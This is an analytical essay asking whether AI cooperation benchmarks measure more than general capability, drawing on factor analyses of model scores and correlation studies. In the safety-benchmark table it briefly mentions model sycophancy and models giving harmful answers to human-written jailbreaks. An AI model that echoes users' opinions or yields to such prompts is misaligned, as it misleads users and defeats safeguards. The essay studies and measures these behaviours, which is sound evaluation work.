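# Do AI Cooperation Benchmarks Measure Anything Beyond General Capability?

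## What cooperation benchmarks claim, and how the claim can be tested

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a set of tasks and a rule for marking the results, so that anyone can compare one system with another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats the tasks and the marking rule as stand-ins for a "phenomenon" that the benchmark's builders care about. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the tasks are grade-school word problems, the marking rule checks whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score shows only how many word problems the model solved, so the claim that it reflects mathematical reasoning in general needs evidence.

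A cooperation benchmark requires an AI system to act with or towards other agents, and its builders read the score as a measure of cooperation or coordination. Most systems that now take such tests are large language models, and models that score well on one test tend to score well on most others, whether the subject is law, chemistry or programming. So a model may top a cooperation benchmark merely because it is generally capable. A developer would then learn nothing from the score about how the model will deal with other agents beyond what an ordinary leaderboard had already shown.

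### Kinds of cooperation benchmark

Some benchmarks put agents into a simulated world. Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tests agents that learn by trial and error. Each of its 80-odd scenarios combines a small world (a map, objects, rules) with a "background population" of other agents. In the world called Clean Up, players earn reward by harvesting berries. The berries grow badly when the river is dirty, but cleaning it takes time away from harvesting. Agents under test can train in the world for any length of time, but they meet the background population only during the test, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as a minority that must adapt to the other agents' habits. Their score is the average reward they collect.

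*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) presents this kind of generalisation to unfamiliar co-players as the way to measure social-cognitive skills. But average reward depends on more than those skills, since an agent that simply navigates the map faster will harvest more berries, and the suite includes some purely competitive games.

Concordia applies the same idea in text. Agents write what they want to do in ordinary language, and a language model called the "game master" decides what happens. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a contest in which 25 teams entered agents for five mixed-motive settings, where the players' interests only partly overlap. In one, workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, wages rise for everybody, but anyone who keeps working earns that day's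 pay. The others involve haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, forming an alliance between two villages and competing on a reality show. Entrants did not know which variations or partners their agents would face.

Smith and colleagues state that the method "measures general cooperative intelligence". They start from an older definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then add a wide range of partners and restrict the goals to mutual gains. On a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario (0) to the highest (1), the average agent scored 0.426, and only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the "rational agent".

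It is hard to tell from the contest whether those numbers measure something other than general capability. Every entry ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams supplied only the scaffolding, the code that gives a model its memory, instructions and calculations. This kept differences between models out of the comparison, as the organisers intended. But we would need to know whether a stronger model would have scored higher on the same scenarios, and a contest with one model cannot show that. Using the same model also does not make the agents equal in general capability, since scaffolding with better memory and arithmetic helps an agent on almost any long task.

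The organisers also labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it should demand. Labels such as persuasion, negotiation and coordination were each associated with a drop of ten to twenty percentage points in the average agent's expected score, which Smith and colleagues consider what one would expect if the benchmark probes those skills. The drops would also be expected if scenarios with a lot of negotiation are just harder for a small model to follow.

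Economic games leave out the story. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player one point more, whatever the other player does. The public goods game extends the same conflict to three players. Each holds 1 point and may put it into a pool, which the rules multiply by 1.5 and share equally, so a contributor gets back only half of the point they gave. The instructions in *The Memory Curse* (2026) give the same return.

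Tewolde and colleagues gave language models four such games and told each model to maximise its own points. In the plain versions, the newer models nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of them. The researchers then added arrangements under which even a selfish player can do well by cooperating, such as repeated rounds or contracts with binding payments. Contracts recovered about 80% of the gain available from full cooperation. With the added arrangements, GPT-4o did worst of the models tested. Tewolde and colleagues describe the resulting scores as a signal of "cooperation-oriented reasoning capabilities". This claim is narrower than Concordia's and easier for a sceptic to accept, since general benchmarks already cover reasoning.

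A last group of benchmarks splits the information needed for a task between several agents. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate. All four know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, so the hill looks like a bad choice. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two hold the facts that rule out the tunnel to East Town. The right answer is North Hill, which is still reachable by its driveway. Nobody tells the agents that they know different things.

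Across 15 models, groups reached the right answer 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues argue that this design separates collective reasoning from individual reasoning, and they report that a model's individual accuracy does not reliably predict how its groups perform. Of the claims described here, this one contradicts the sceptic most directly. However, most of the models scored above 80% when they had all the facts, and when nearly all models do well individually, differences in their accuracy can predict little about group performance.

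The Cooperative AI Foundation, which sponsored the Concordia contest, has published doubts about tests built on such scenarios. Its *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points out that simple games are easy to score but reveal little about complicated settings, where cooperativeness is hard to distinguish from generic reasoning. It also separates capabilities from propensities. For cooperation, these are cooperative ability (how well a system can coordinate when it tries) and cooperative disposition (how far it tends to help or share when it could do otherwise). GPT-4o's results above suggest that the two can diverge.

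### Terms from psychological testing

Psychologists who built tests of social intelligence faced the same question, since they had to show that the tests measured more than general intelligence. The vocabulary they developed for such problems also applies to AI.

A *construct* is a property that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs such as shyness with height, which people can measure directly with a tape. Construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence about the construct.

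*Correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. For example, height and weight are positively correlated among adults, while mileage and price are negatively correlated among used cars.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms now and 74 a minute later is unreliable. Reliability matters for interpreting the Concordia contest, where the agent that led the first round by Elo rating (a points system from chess) came last of six in the final, below the baseline. Its partners had changed in between, so the fall may show that its performance really depends on its partners. It may also be noise, and the two rankings alone are not enough to tell which.

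*Convergent validity* means that tests of the same construct agree. For example, two French exams from different schools should rank the same pupils in roughly the same order. *Discriminant validity* means that tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same construct do. A maths exam has poor discriminant validity if its questions are so wordy that its marks closely track pupils' reading marks, even if the exam is perfectly reliable.

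A test has *criterion validity* if its scores are related to an outcome outside the test, which psychologists call the criterion. A driving test has it if people who pass with high marks later have fewer accidents. *Incremental validity* is how much a new test improves predictions of such an outcome when added to the tests already in use. An employer who already has an applicant's school grades should pay for an interview only if the two together predict job performance better than grades alone.

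Benchmark builders do not routinely supply this evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity and 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena.

### Models as test subjects

To apply these ideas to benchmarks, researchers treat each AI model as a person taking a set of tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of benchmarks for paid professional work, treats the benchmarks as test items and the models as respondents. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sees an advantage in this approach because models, unlike human volunteers, can take another hundred tests without getting tired. However, running more tests does not make up for having too few models.

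A psychologist can recruit hundreds of people, but there are few models to test. Li and colleagues tested 15. *CoopEval* had six entrants but only five distinct models, because one entered both with and without a reasoning step. Even with six independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 15, it has to reach about 0.51.

The models tested are also not independent of one another. The 15 models in HiddenBench come from four families (GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama), and models from one company usually share data and training methods. Li and colleagues found that the Gemini models were consistently ahead in group work. That could be a cooperative skill, but it could equally be a family habit, such as volunteering more detail in conversation, that happens to suit this test. Models from different companies may also resemble one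 another. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that the newer models they tested all defect because developers now train nearly all models on reasoning text that earlier models produced.

Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on two otherwise unrelated benchmarks can correlate strongly across a sample of old and new models. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of mixed ages, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

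### The sceptical argument

Someone who thinks cooperation benchmarks measure only general capability can set the case out as follows.

1. One statistical dimension, the general capability factor, accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks.
2. Cooperation scores depend heavily on that factor.
3. Once the part of a cooperation score that general capability predicts has gone, nothing reliable remains.
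4. Nothing that remains predicts any outcome outside the test that capability does not predict already.

If all four hold, a cooperation benchmark is an expensive way of finding out how capable a model is.

A dominant general factor can make two cooperation benchmarks appear to have convergent validity when they agree only because both follow general capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity, acknowledges that its discriminant analyses do not account for such a factor. Even if the general factor turned out to be weak, a cooperation score might still duplicate something narrower, such as reading comprehension.

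Cooperative ability could be real even if cooperation scores depend heavily on the general capability factor. Freiesleben notes that the leading theory of human abilities expects reasoning, memory and other abilities to correlate, and that psychologists model the overlap with a general factor called *g*. Few psychologists conclude from this that memory does not exist. Likewise, if cooperative ability is real and draws on general skills, it should correlate strongly with capability. The correlation can also be negative. Tewolde and colleagues cite studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperate less, and a score that fell predictably as capability rose would be as redundant as one that rose with it.

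The argument therefore depends on what is left over. If this remainder is pure noise, it cannot predict anything, so the fourth premise follows from the third. The third does not follow from the fourth, because a remainder could be perfectly stable and still useless for prediction, for instance if it came from the way one benchmark phrases its instructions. *One Capability or Many?* makes a related point about economic benchmarks, where asking whether a group of tests forms its own factor and asking whether it improves prediction can give different answers.

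Because there are so few models, the third premise is especially easy to accept by default. An analysis of 15 related models would often miss a small but real cooperative component, so finding no remainder does not show that none exists. Testing the fourth premise is difficult for a different reason, because it requires existing records of how models behaved towards other agents outside any test.

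## The general capability factor in language model scores

The sceptical argument begins with the claim that one dimension accounts for most of the differences between language models' scores across benchmarks. Psychologists have made the same kind of claim about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed the general factor *g*. Researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

### From a table of scores to a factor

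Researchers first put all the benchmarks on one scale by adjusting each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. A table with ten benchmarks then has a total variance of 10. Next they calculate the correlation between every pair of columns and arrange the results in a ten-by-ten grid, the *correlation matrix*. Its diagonal is all 1s because every benchmark correlates perfectly with itself.

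The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the ten columns that varies most from model to model. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would raise the variance. Each later component, up to the tenth, is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The ten components' variances add up to 10, so dividing one component's variance by 10 gives the share of the differences between models that it captures.

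If every pair among ten benchmarks correlates at 0.72, the benchmarks are interchangeable, so the first component weights them equally, at 1/√10 each. Its variance is the sum of all 100 entries in the correlation matrix, divided by 10. Ten entries are 1 and ninety are 0.72, so the variance is (10 + 64.8) / 10 = 7.48. The first component therefore accounts for 7.48 / 10, or about 75%, of the total variance. The other nine components split the remaining 2.52 equally, so each accounts for less than 3%.

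The result of this calculation depends on how many benchmarks there are, but not on why they correlate. Five benchmarks that correlate at 0.72 give (1 + 4 × 0.72) / 5, or about 78%.

Even a table of random numbers has a first component that looks bigger than the rest, because the method fits its weights to chance patterns in the data. *Parallel analysis* accounts for this by generating many random tables the same size as the real one, extracting the components from each, and keeping only the real components that are larger than their random counterparts. An older rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, keeps any component with a variance above 1, which is more than a single benchmark contributes.

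Principal components summarise all the variance in the table, including variance specific to one benchmark, whereas *factor analysis* is used to explain only the variance that benchmarks share. It assumes that each score is a loading (how strongly the benchmark follows the factor) multiplied by the model's level on the factor, plus a part unique to that benchmark. With one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. In the example, every loading would be √0.72, or about 0.85, and the factor would account for 72% of the variance, compared with 75% for the first principal component.

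Published percentages can differ by much more than that, even for the same data. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, scored 83 models on eight tasks in Danish. They report that the first principal component explains 75% of the variance and the first factor explains 93%. Their first two factors add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the 93% is a share of the variance the tasks have in common, not of the total variance. A figure for "variance explained" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it refers to shared or total variance.

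### From three factors to one

One of the first studies to apply these methods to language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), settled on three factors rather than one. It analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (skill at predicting the next piece of a text). Together, the three accounted for 82% of the variance. They were also correlated with each other, reasoning with comprehension at 0.51, so there could still be a broader factor above them.

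With almost as many tasks as models, the three-factor model fit the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where researchers usually look for at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues found much the same grouping with a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples, which is somewhat reassuring. However, 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The language-modelling factor may also partly reflect method variance, because three of the four tasks that define it are scored differently from the rest, by how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of text.

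*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a simpler pattern in a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. All 12 tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average, whereas human cognitive tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities, but the four-factor model did not give an interpretable solution. The scores instead fitted a model with a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and one narrower factor that mixed knowledge with reading.

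They also report an *omega hierarchical* of 0.94, meaning that the general factor alone accounts for 94% of the variance in the models' total scores across all the tests. In human test batteries, the figure is usually in the 0.80s. A ranking of these models by total score would therefore reflect very little except the general factor.

Nine of the 12 tests, though, came from a single exam, MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. Scores on these tests may be correlated partly because they share a format. Ilić and Gignac accept that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor.

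### Newer models and benchmarks

Most of those models and several of the tests are now obsolete. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten newer benchmarks, including tests of science, coding, long documents and work in a computer terminal. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. This figure is the average squared loading from a factor analysis, so it implies that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.75 on average. The loadings ranged from 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, to 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic questions.

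Of the ten benchmarks, τ-Bench comes closest to testing how a model deals with someone else, since the model has to help a simulated customer through a conversation. Its loading on the general factor was 0.818, which means the factor accounts for about two-thirds (0.818² ≈ 0.67) of the variance in models' τ-Bench scores. The rest is a mix of noise and whatever is specific to the test.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, sorted 15 benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and compared them by rank correlation, which measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the models, regardless of the size of the gaps. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for two from different categories. The categories therefore show some discriminant validity, but maths and coding benchmarks still rank models in a similar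 order. Individual correlations can be unreliable because Epoch accepted pairs with as few as five models in common.

Epoch cites this agreement as the reason for its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, which Epoch notes is unsurprising because the index is built from them.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, in which the first component explains only about half of the variance. The first component explained 75% in the 156-model analysis and 79.4% among the benchmarks of paid work in *One Capability or Many?*. Epoch's benchmarks are more varied, and include video questions and a factory-building game. Epoch also estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This probably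 pushes the data towards a single dimension, since the estimates follow the pattern of models that already look alike.

The second component was borderline in the parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to benchmarks in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weights to vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so it was called "Claudiness". Epoch attributes this to Anthropic's focus on models that write code and act on their own, without the same effort in advanced maths. A second dimension in cooperation scores could likewise be real and still reflect only what different companies choose to train.

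One factor is not always enough to describe the scores. Holm and colleagues ran their analysis on four other leaderboards, with between 90 and 2,859 models each, and parallel analysis retained a second factor every time. The second factor's size ranged from 3% to 19% by their measure.

A factor also summarises only the tests it was extracted from. Besides the factor analysis, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology. The average score on these correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, so together they added little to the ranking. But one of them, a set of picture puzzles called Raven's matrices, correlated with the standard benchmarks at just 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.57 to 0.68, so the puzzles may not be as independent as they look. Still, a factor extracted from tests that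 models take alone cannot establish how closely scores on a test with partners will follow it.

### One shared ability or many trained together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce such a factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers work on all these abilities because customers want models that can do many things.

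The ten-benchmark example could reflect either a single ability or separate skills that developers train together. Suppose the ten skills are unrelated, but developers with large budgets train all ten well and developers with small budgets train all ten badly. If budget correlates at 0.85 with the score on each benchmark and nothing else links the scores, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, and the first component again accounts for 75% of the variance. Someone who has only the scores cannot tell this case from a single ability with a loading of 0.85 on every benchmark.

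Psychologists have long argued over the same ambiguity in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates "psychometric" *g*, a regularity in test scores, from "psychological" *g*, a single capacity that causes the regularity. Many researchers accept the first and reject the second. Godfrey Thomson, for example, argued in 1916 that tests would correlate if they drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

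Epoch treats the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because strength in agentic work did not bring strength in maths. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be partly wasted if one improvement carried over to everything. But the skills might carry over even though developers spend the money. Epoch suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained on follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

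### Release date, size and training data

Epoch gives two examples of how the range of release dates in a sample affects correlations between benchmarks. METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those on other benchmarks. Epoch notes that a wide range of dates helps explain some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models do differ.

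Krakauer's main analysis uses 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), coding (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in the individual benchmarks. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line, which shows how good the model was for its time.

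After this adjustment, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance. (The formula from the worked example gives the same answer: (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 is about 0.77.) So release date accounted for only part of the general factor. The rest may still have little to do with a shared ability, since models released around the same time can come from very different training efforts. On Krakauer's scale, where the weakest model in the sample scores 0 and the strongest scores 100, GPT-4 scored 58, while Llama 2 70B Chat, released four months later, scored 0.

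Another way to deal with time is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer did this with four of the benchmarks and found that the first component's share rose and then fell:

| Release period | Models | Share held by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

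Krakauer connects the fall to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and suggests that models are becoming more specialised. That may be right, but the last group has only four models. With four models, at most three components can have any variance, so the first would hold at least a third of the total even if the scores were random. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor. The fall could also be a ceiling effect. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of these benchmarks, and when scores bunch together at the top, small chance differences decide the order and the correlations drop.

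Krakauer sees another sign of specialisation in what is left of the scores after the first component is removed. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so the first component was close to a plain average, and what remained of each score was roughly its distance from that average. These distances always add up to zero, so high ones must be offset by low ones, and five with equal variance will correlate at −1/4 on average, whatever the data. The arithmetic does not explain the two strong positive correlations, between competition maths and science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and coding (0.53). These pairs might be real groupings, although the correlation between competition maths and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between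 the second period and the third.

Ilić and Gignac's sample offers better evidence on models from the same period. Before the final cut to 591 models, the middle half were submitted to Hugging Face within about 99 days of each other. An old model can be submitted late, but release date is still much less likely to produce correlations averaging 0.73 when the dates are spread over months rather than six years.

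Those models ranged from around 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than 80 billion. Parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, accounting for a little under 30% of its variance. Most of the gain in the general factor came below about 10 billion parameters. Burnell and colleagues found that size correlated with all three of their factors, most strongly with comprehension, at 0.70. Parameter count is a crude measure of how much went into a model, but Ilić and Gignac could not get figures on the quantity and quality of training data for enough models to test those as well.

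Training data could make scores in different subjects correlate without a common mechanism. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise against benchmarks they know. Text that appears equally often in every model's training data cannot explain why one model outscores another. But the same text covers law, chemistry and programming, so a developer who uses more of it, or cleans it better, will gain in all three.

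### Differences between models and mechanisms inside one

The general factor is a useful summary of scores, but it becomes misleading when people treat it as a part of each model. Cities with more libraries also tend to have more restaurants, hospitals and bus routes, and a principal component analysis of these counts would give a dominant first component that tracks population. This would not mean that one part of a city produces both libraries and restaurants, or that a new library would cause a restaurant to open. Similarly, the general factor shows that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on another, but not that the same mechanism produces both results or that training a model on one benchmark will improve it on the other.

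A model's score on the general factor is the same in every setting, so it also cannot explain why the model succeeds in one setting and fails in another. Haznitrama and colleagues had models search for tokens hidden in a set of boxes. On the harder version, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when given only a picture of the boxes and 0.989 when given a text description as well.

Finally, factor analysis cannot detect an ability that all the models have to the same degree. If all the models in a sample were equally good at working out what a partner knows, that ability would add nothing to the correlations and no factor would correspond to it, even if every task required it. A separate ability that developers happened to improve in step with everything else would be just as hard to find, because its effect on scores would be counted as part of the general factor. To detect either kind of ability, researchers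 would have to look inside the models, or train a model on one skill and see what else changes.

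## Correlating cooperation scores with general capability

The simplest way to test whether a cooperation score depends on general capability is to correlate the two across models. Researchers run the same models on a cooperation benchmark and a set of ordinary benchmarks, then combine each model's ordinary scores into one capability score. A correlation close to 1 suggests that the cooperation benchmark may mostly repeat information that ordinary benchmarks already provide.

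### The test applied to safety benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this test on AI safety benchmarks, which are meant to measure properties such as truthfulness and fairness. They worried that a company could train a bigger model, see its safety scores rise, and present the gain as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school maths, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, while the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

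The paper used two reference points for a high correlation. Its capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. It treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
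| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

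Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, and it was hard to guess in advance which ones would. AdvGLUE, for instance, tests robustness by adding typos and misleading paraphrases to questions from an older language test called GLUE. Its correlation with capability was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the original questions. The added difficulty did not lower the correlation, and adding a partner to a reasoning task might not either.

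The way a benchmark is scored can affect its correlation with general capability as much as its questions do. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the actual outcome, correlated with accuracy at 0.96. Calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy among answers given with similar confidence, correlated with it at only 0.20. The difference arises because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, and the second term dominates across models of very different accuracy. A cooperation benchmark that scores agents by their total reward could have the same problem, since total reward also depends on skills that have nothing to do with the partner.

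Ren and colleagues were not worried about negative correlations, because a company cannot pass off a bigger model as a safer one if the bigger model scores worse. But capability scores predict the WMDP ranking about as well as they predict the QuALITY ranking, so WMDP scores are just as redundant.

### Past models and the benchmark itself

One objection to this method is that the correlation depends on which models are tested and may be weak evidence about the benchmark itself. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training. TruthfulQA scores could therefore rise with capability because companies improved both at once, even if neither improvement caused the other. If developers started to remove knowledge about weapons from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive even though the questions stayed the same. Someone who wanted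 a low correlation could also choose models that produce one.

The correlations in *Safetywashing* vary with the type of model sampled. TruthfulQA correlated with capability at 0.81 among chat models and 0.70 among base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. For MT-Bench, the correlations were 0.79 among chat models and 0.64 among base models. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers reassess the correlations as training methods change.

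How much this matters depends on how the correlation is used. Ren and colleagues wanted to know which safety problems would go away as models improved, and the past trend is reasonable evidence about that. Judging whether a benchmark measures cooperation requires knowing why the scores move together, which the trend alone cannot show. In the prisoner's dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues ran, newer models defected more than GPT-4o did. A negative correlation across those models could reflect a training choice that developers might later reverse.

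### Social measures tested against capability

Hardly any of the better-known cooperation and social benchmarks come with a correlation between their scores and general capability. One recent exception is *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which studies herding, the tendency to follow what others have chosen. It adapts a well-known experiment in which people downloaded songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one "world" of 1,440 agents, no agent saw the others' recommendations. In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw a running count of recommendations beside each title ("weak influence"), and in another eight the list was also sorted by popularity ("strong influence").

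Hashemi and colleagues ran this experiment with 13 models, one model at a time. They measured herding by how far recommendations in an influenced world departed from those in the independent one, and compared this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks for coding, science and other tasks. The rank correlation was −0.851 under strong influence and −0.551 under weak influence, so more capable models tended to follow the crowd less. A second measure, how much the outcome varied between parallel worlds, had correlations with the index of −0.733 under strong influence and −0.719 under weak influence.

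The ability to weigh other agents' judgements without simply copying them is useful in a group, although herding is not the same as cooperation. With the same models and songs, capability accounts for about 72% of the variance in the models' ranks under strong influence (0.851²) and about 30% under weak influence.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) introduces ALEM, a coordination benchmark in the form of a survival game where three agents gather materials, craft tools and fight monsters. Some tasks need several agents to act on the same target at the same moment, and others need one agent to finish, within a few steps, what another has started. The game awards separate points for coordination and for ordinary progress, which the paper calls "base" reward.

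Each of the 13 models tested worked in a team with copies of itself. The teams earned about 6% of the available reward on average, and larger models did not consistently earn more. On the hardest setting, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters earned 2.6% while Qwen3.5 with 9 billion earned 3.6%, and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters (7.4%) beat a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion (6.2%). This is weak evidence that coordination is separate from capability, since parameter count is a crude measure of capability, especially for models that use only a fraction of their parameters at any one time.

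Tessera and colleagues rest more of their case on GPT-5.4, which came second on base reward on the hardest setting (11.8%) but earned only 4.2% of the coordination reward, less than half of what the much smaller Gemma model earned. They conclude that coordination is a bottleneck distinct from individual competence. In a rough check using their published scores for all the models, the correlation between base and coordination reward on the hardest setting is 0.71. It rises to 0.94 without GPT-5.4 and falls to 0.45 without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led on both rewards. So removing one model can make coordination look nearly identical to general competence or only loosely related to it. Base reward is also an imperfect measure of general capability, because the agents earn it in the same game and through the same interface as the coordination reward.

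Changing the conditions for a single model gives a better argument for a distinct skill. When Tessera and colleagues stopped the agents from sending messages, Gemini's coordination reward fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its base reward fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. The coordination tasks clearly need communication more than the base tasks do. But this doesn't show that communication is independent of capability, since reducing the amount of reasoning lowered both kinds of reward.

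*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, but its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. In the benchmark, 15 models write the next line for a character in a social scene, such as a café meeting between a successful founder and a former colleague whose department is being restructured. Human judges choose the better of two responses. The claim is based on two pairs of models that do about equally well on science, coding and agent benchmarks but came out far apart in the judges' ranking. But 15 models make 105 pairs, and a few such mismatches would be expected even if social and general scores correlated at 0.8. At that correlation, the standard deviation of social scores among models with identical general scores would still be 60% of that for the whole group (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6). Smaller models also came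 last, as would be expected if social scores largely reflected general capability.

Older or broader tests offer hints of a correlation but no usable coefficient. In *SOTOPIA* (2023), models role-play characters with private goals. GPT-4 did best at achieving those goals, followed by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and MPT, which is roughly the order one would expect from their general ability. However, four models would fall into any particular order by chance about once in 24 times, and MPT was slightly better than GPT-4 at keeping secrets. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or believe, and concludes that larger and more advanced models tend to score higher. The Concordia contest used a single small model, so it provides no coefficient either, but Smith and colleagues attribute many of its agents'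 failures, such as losing track of their goals, to that model's limits.

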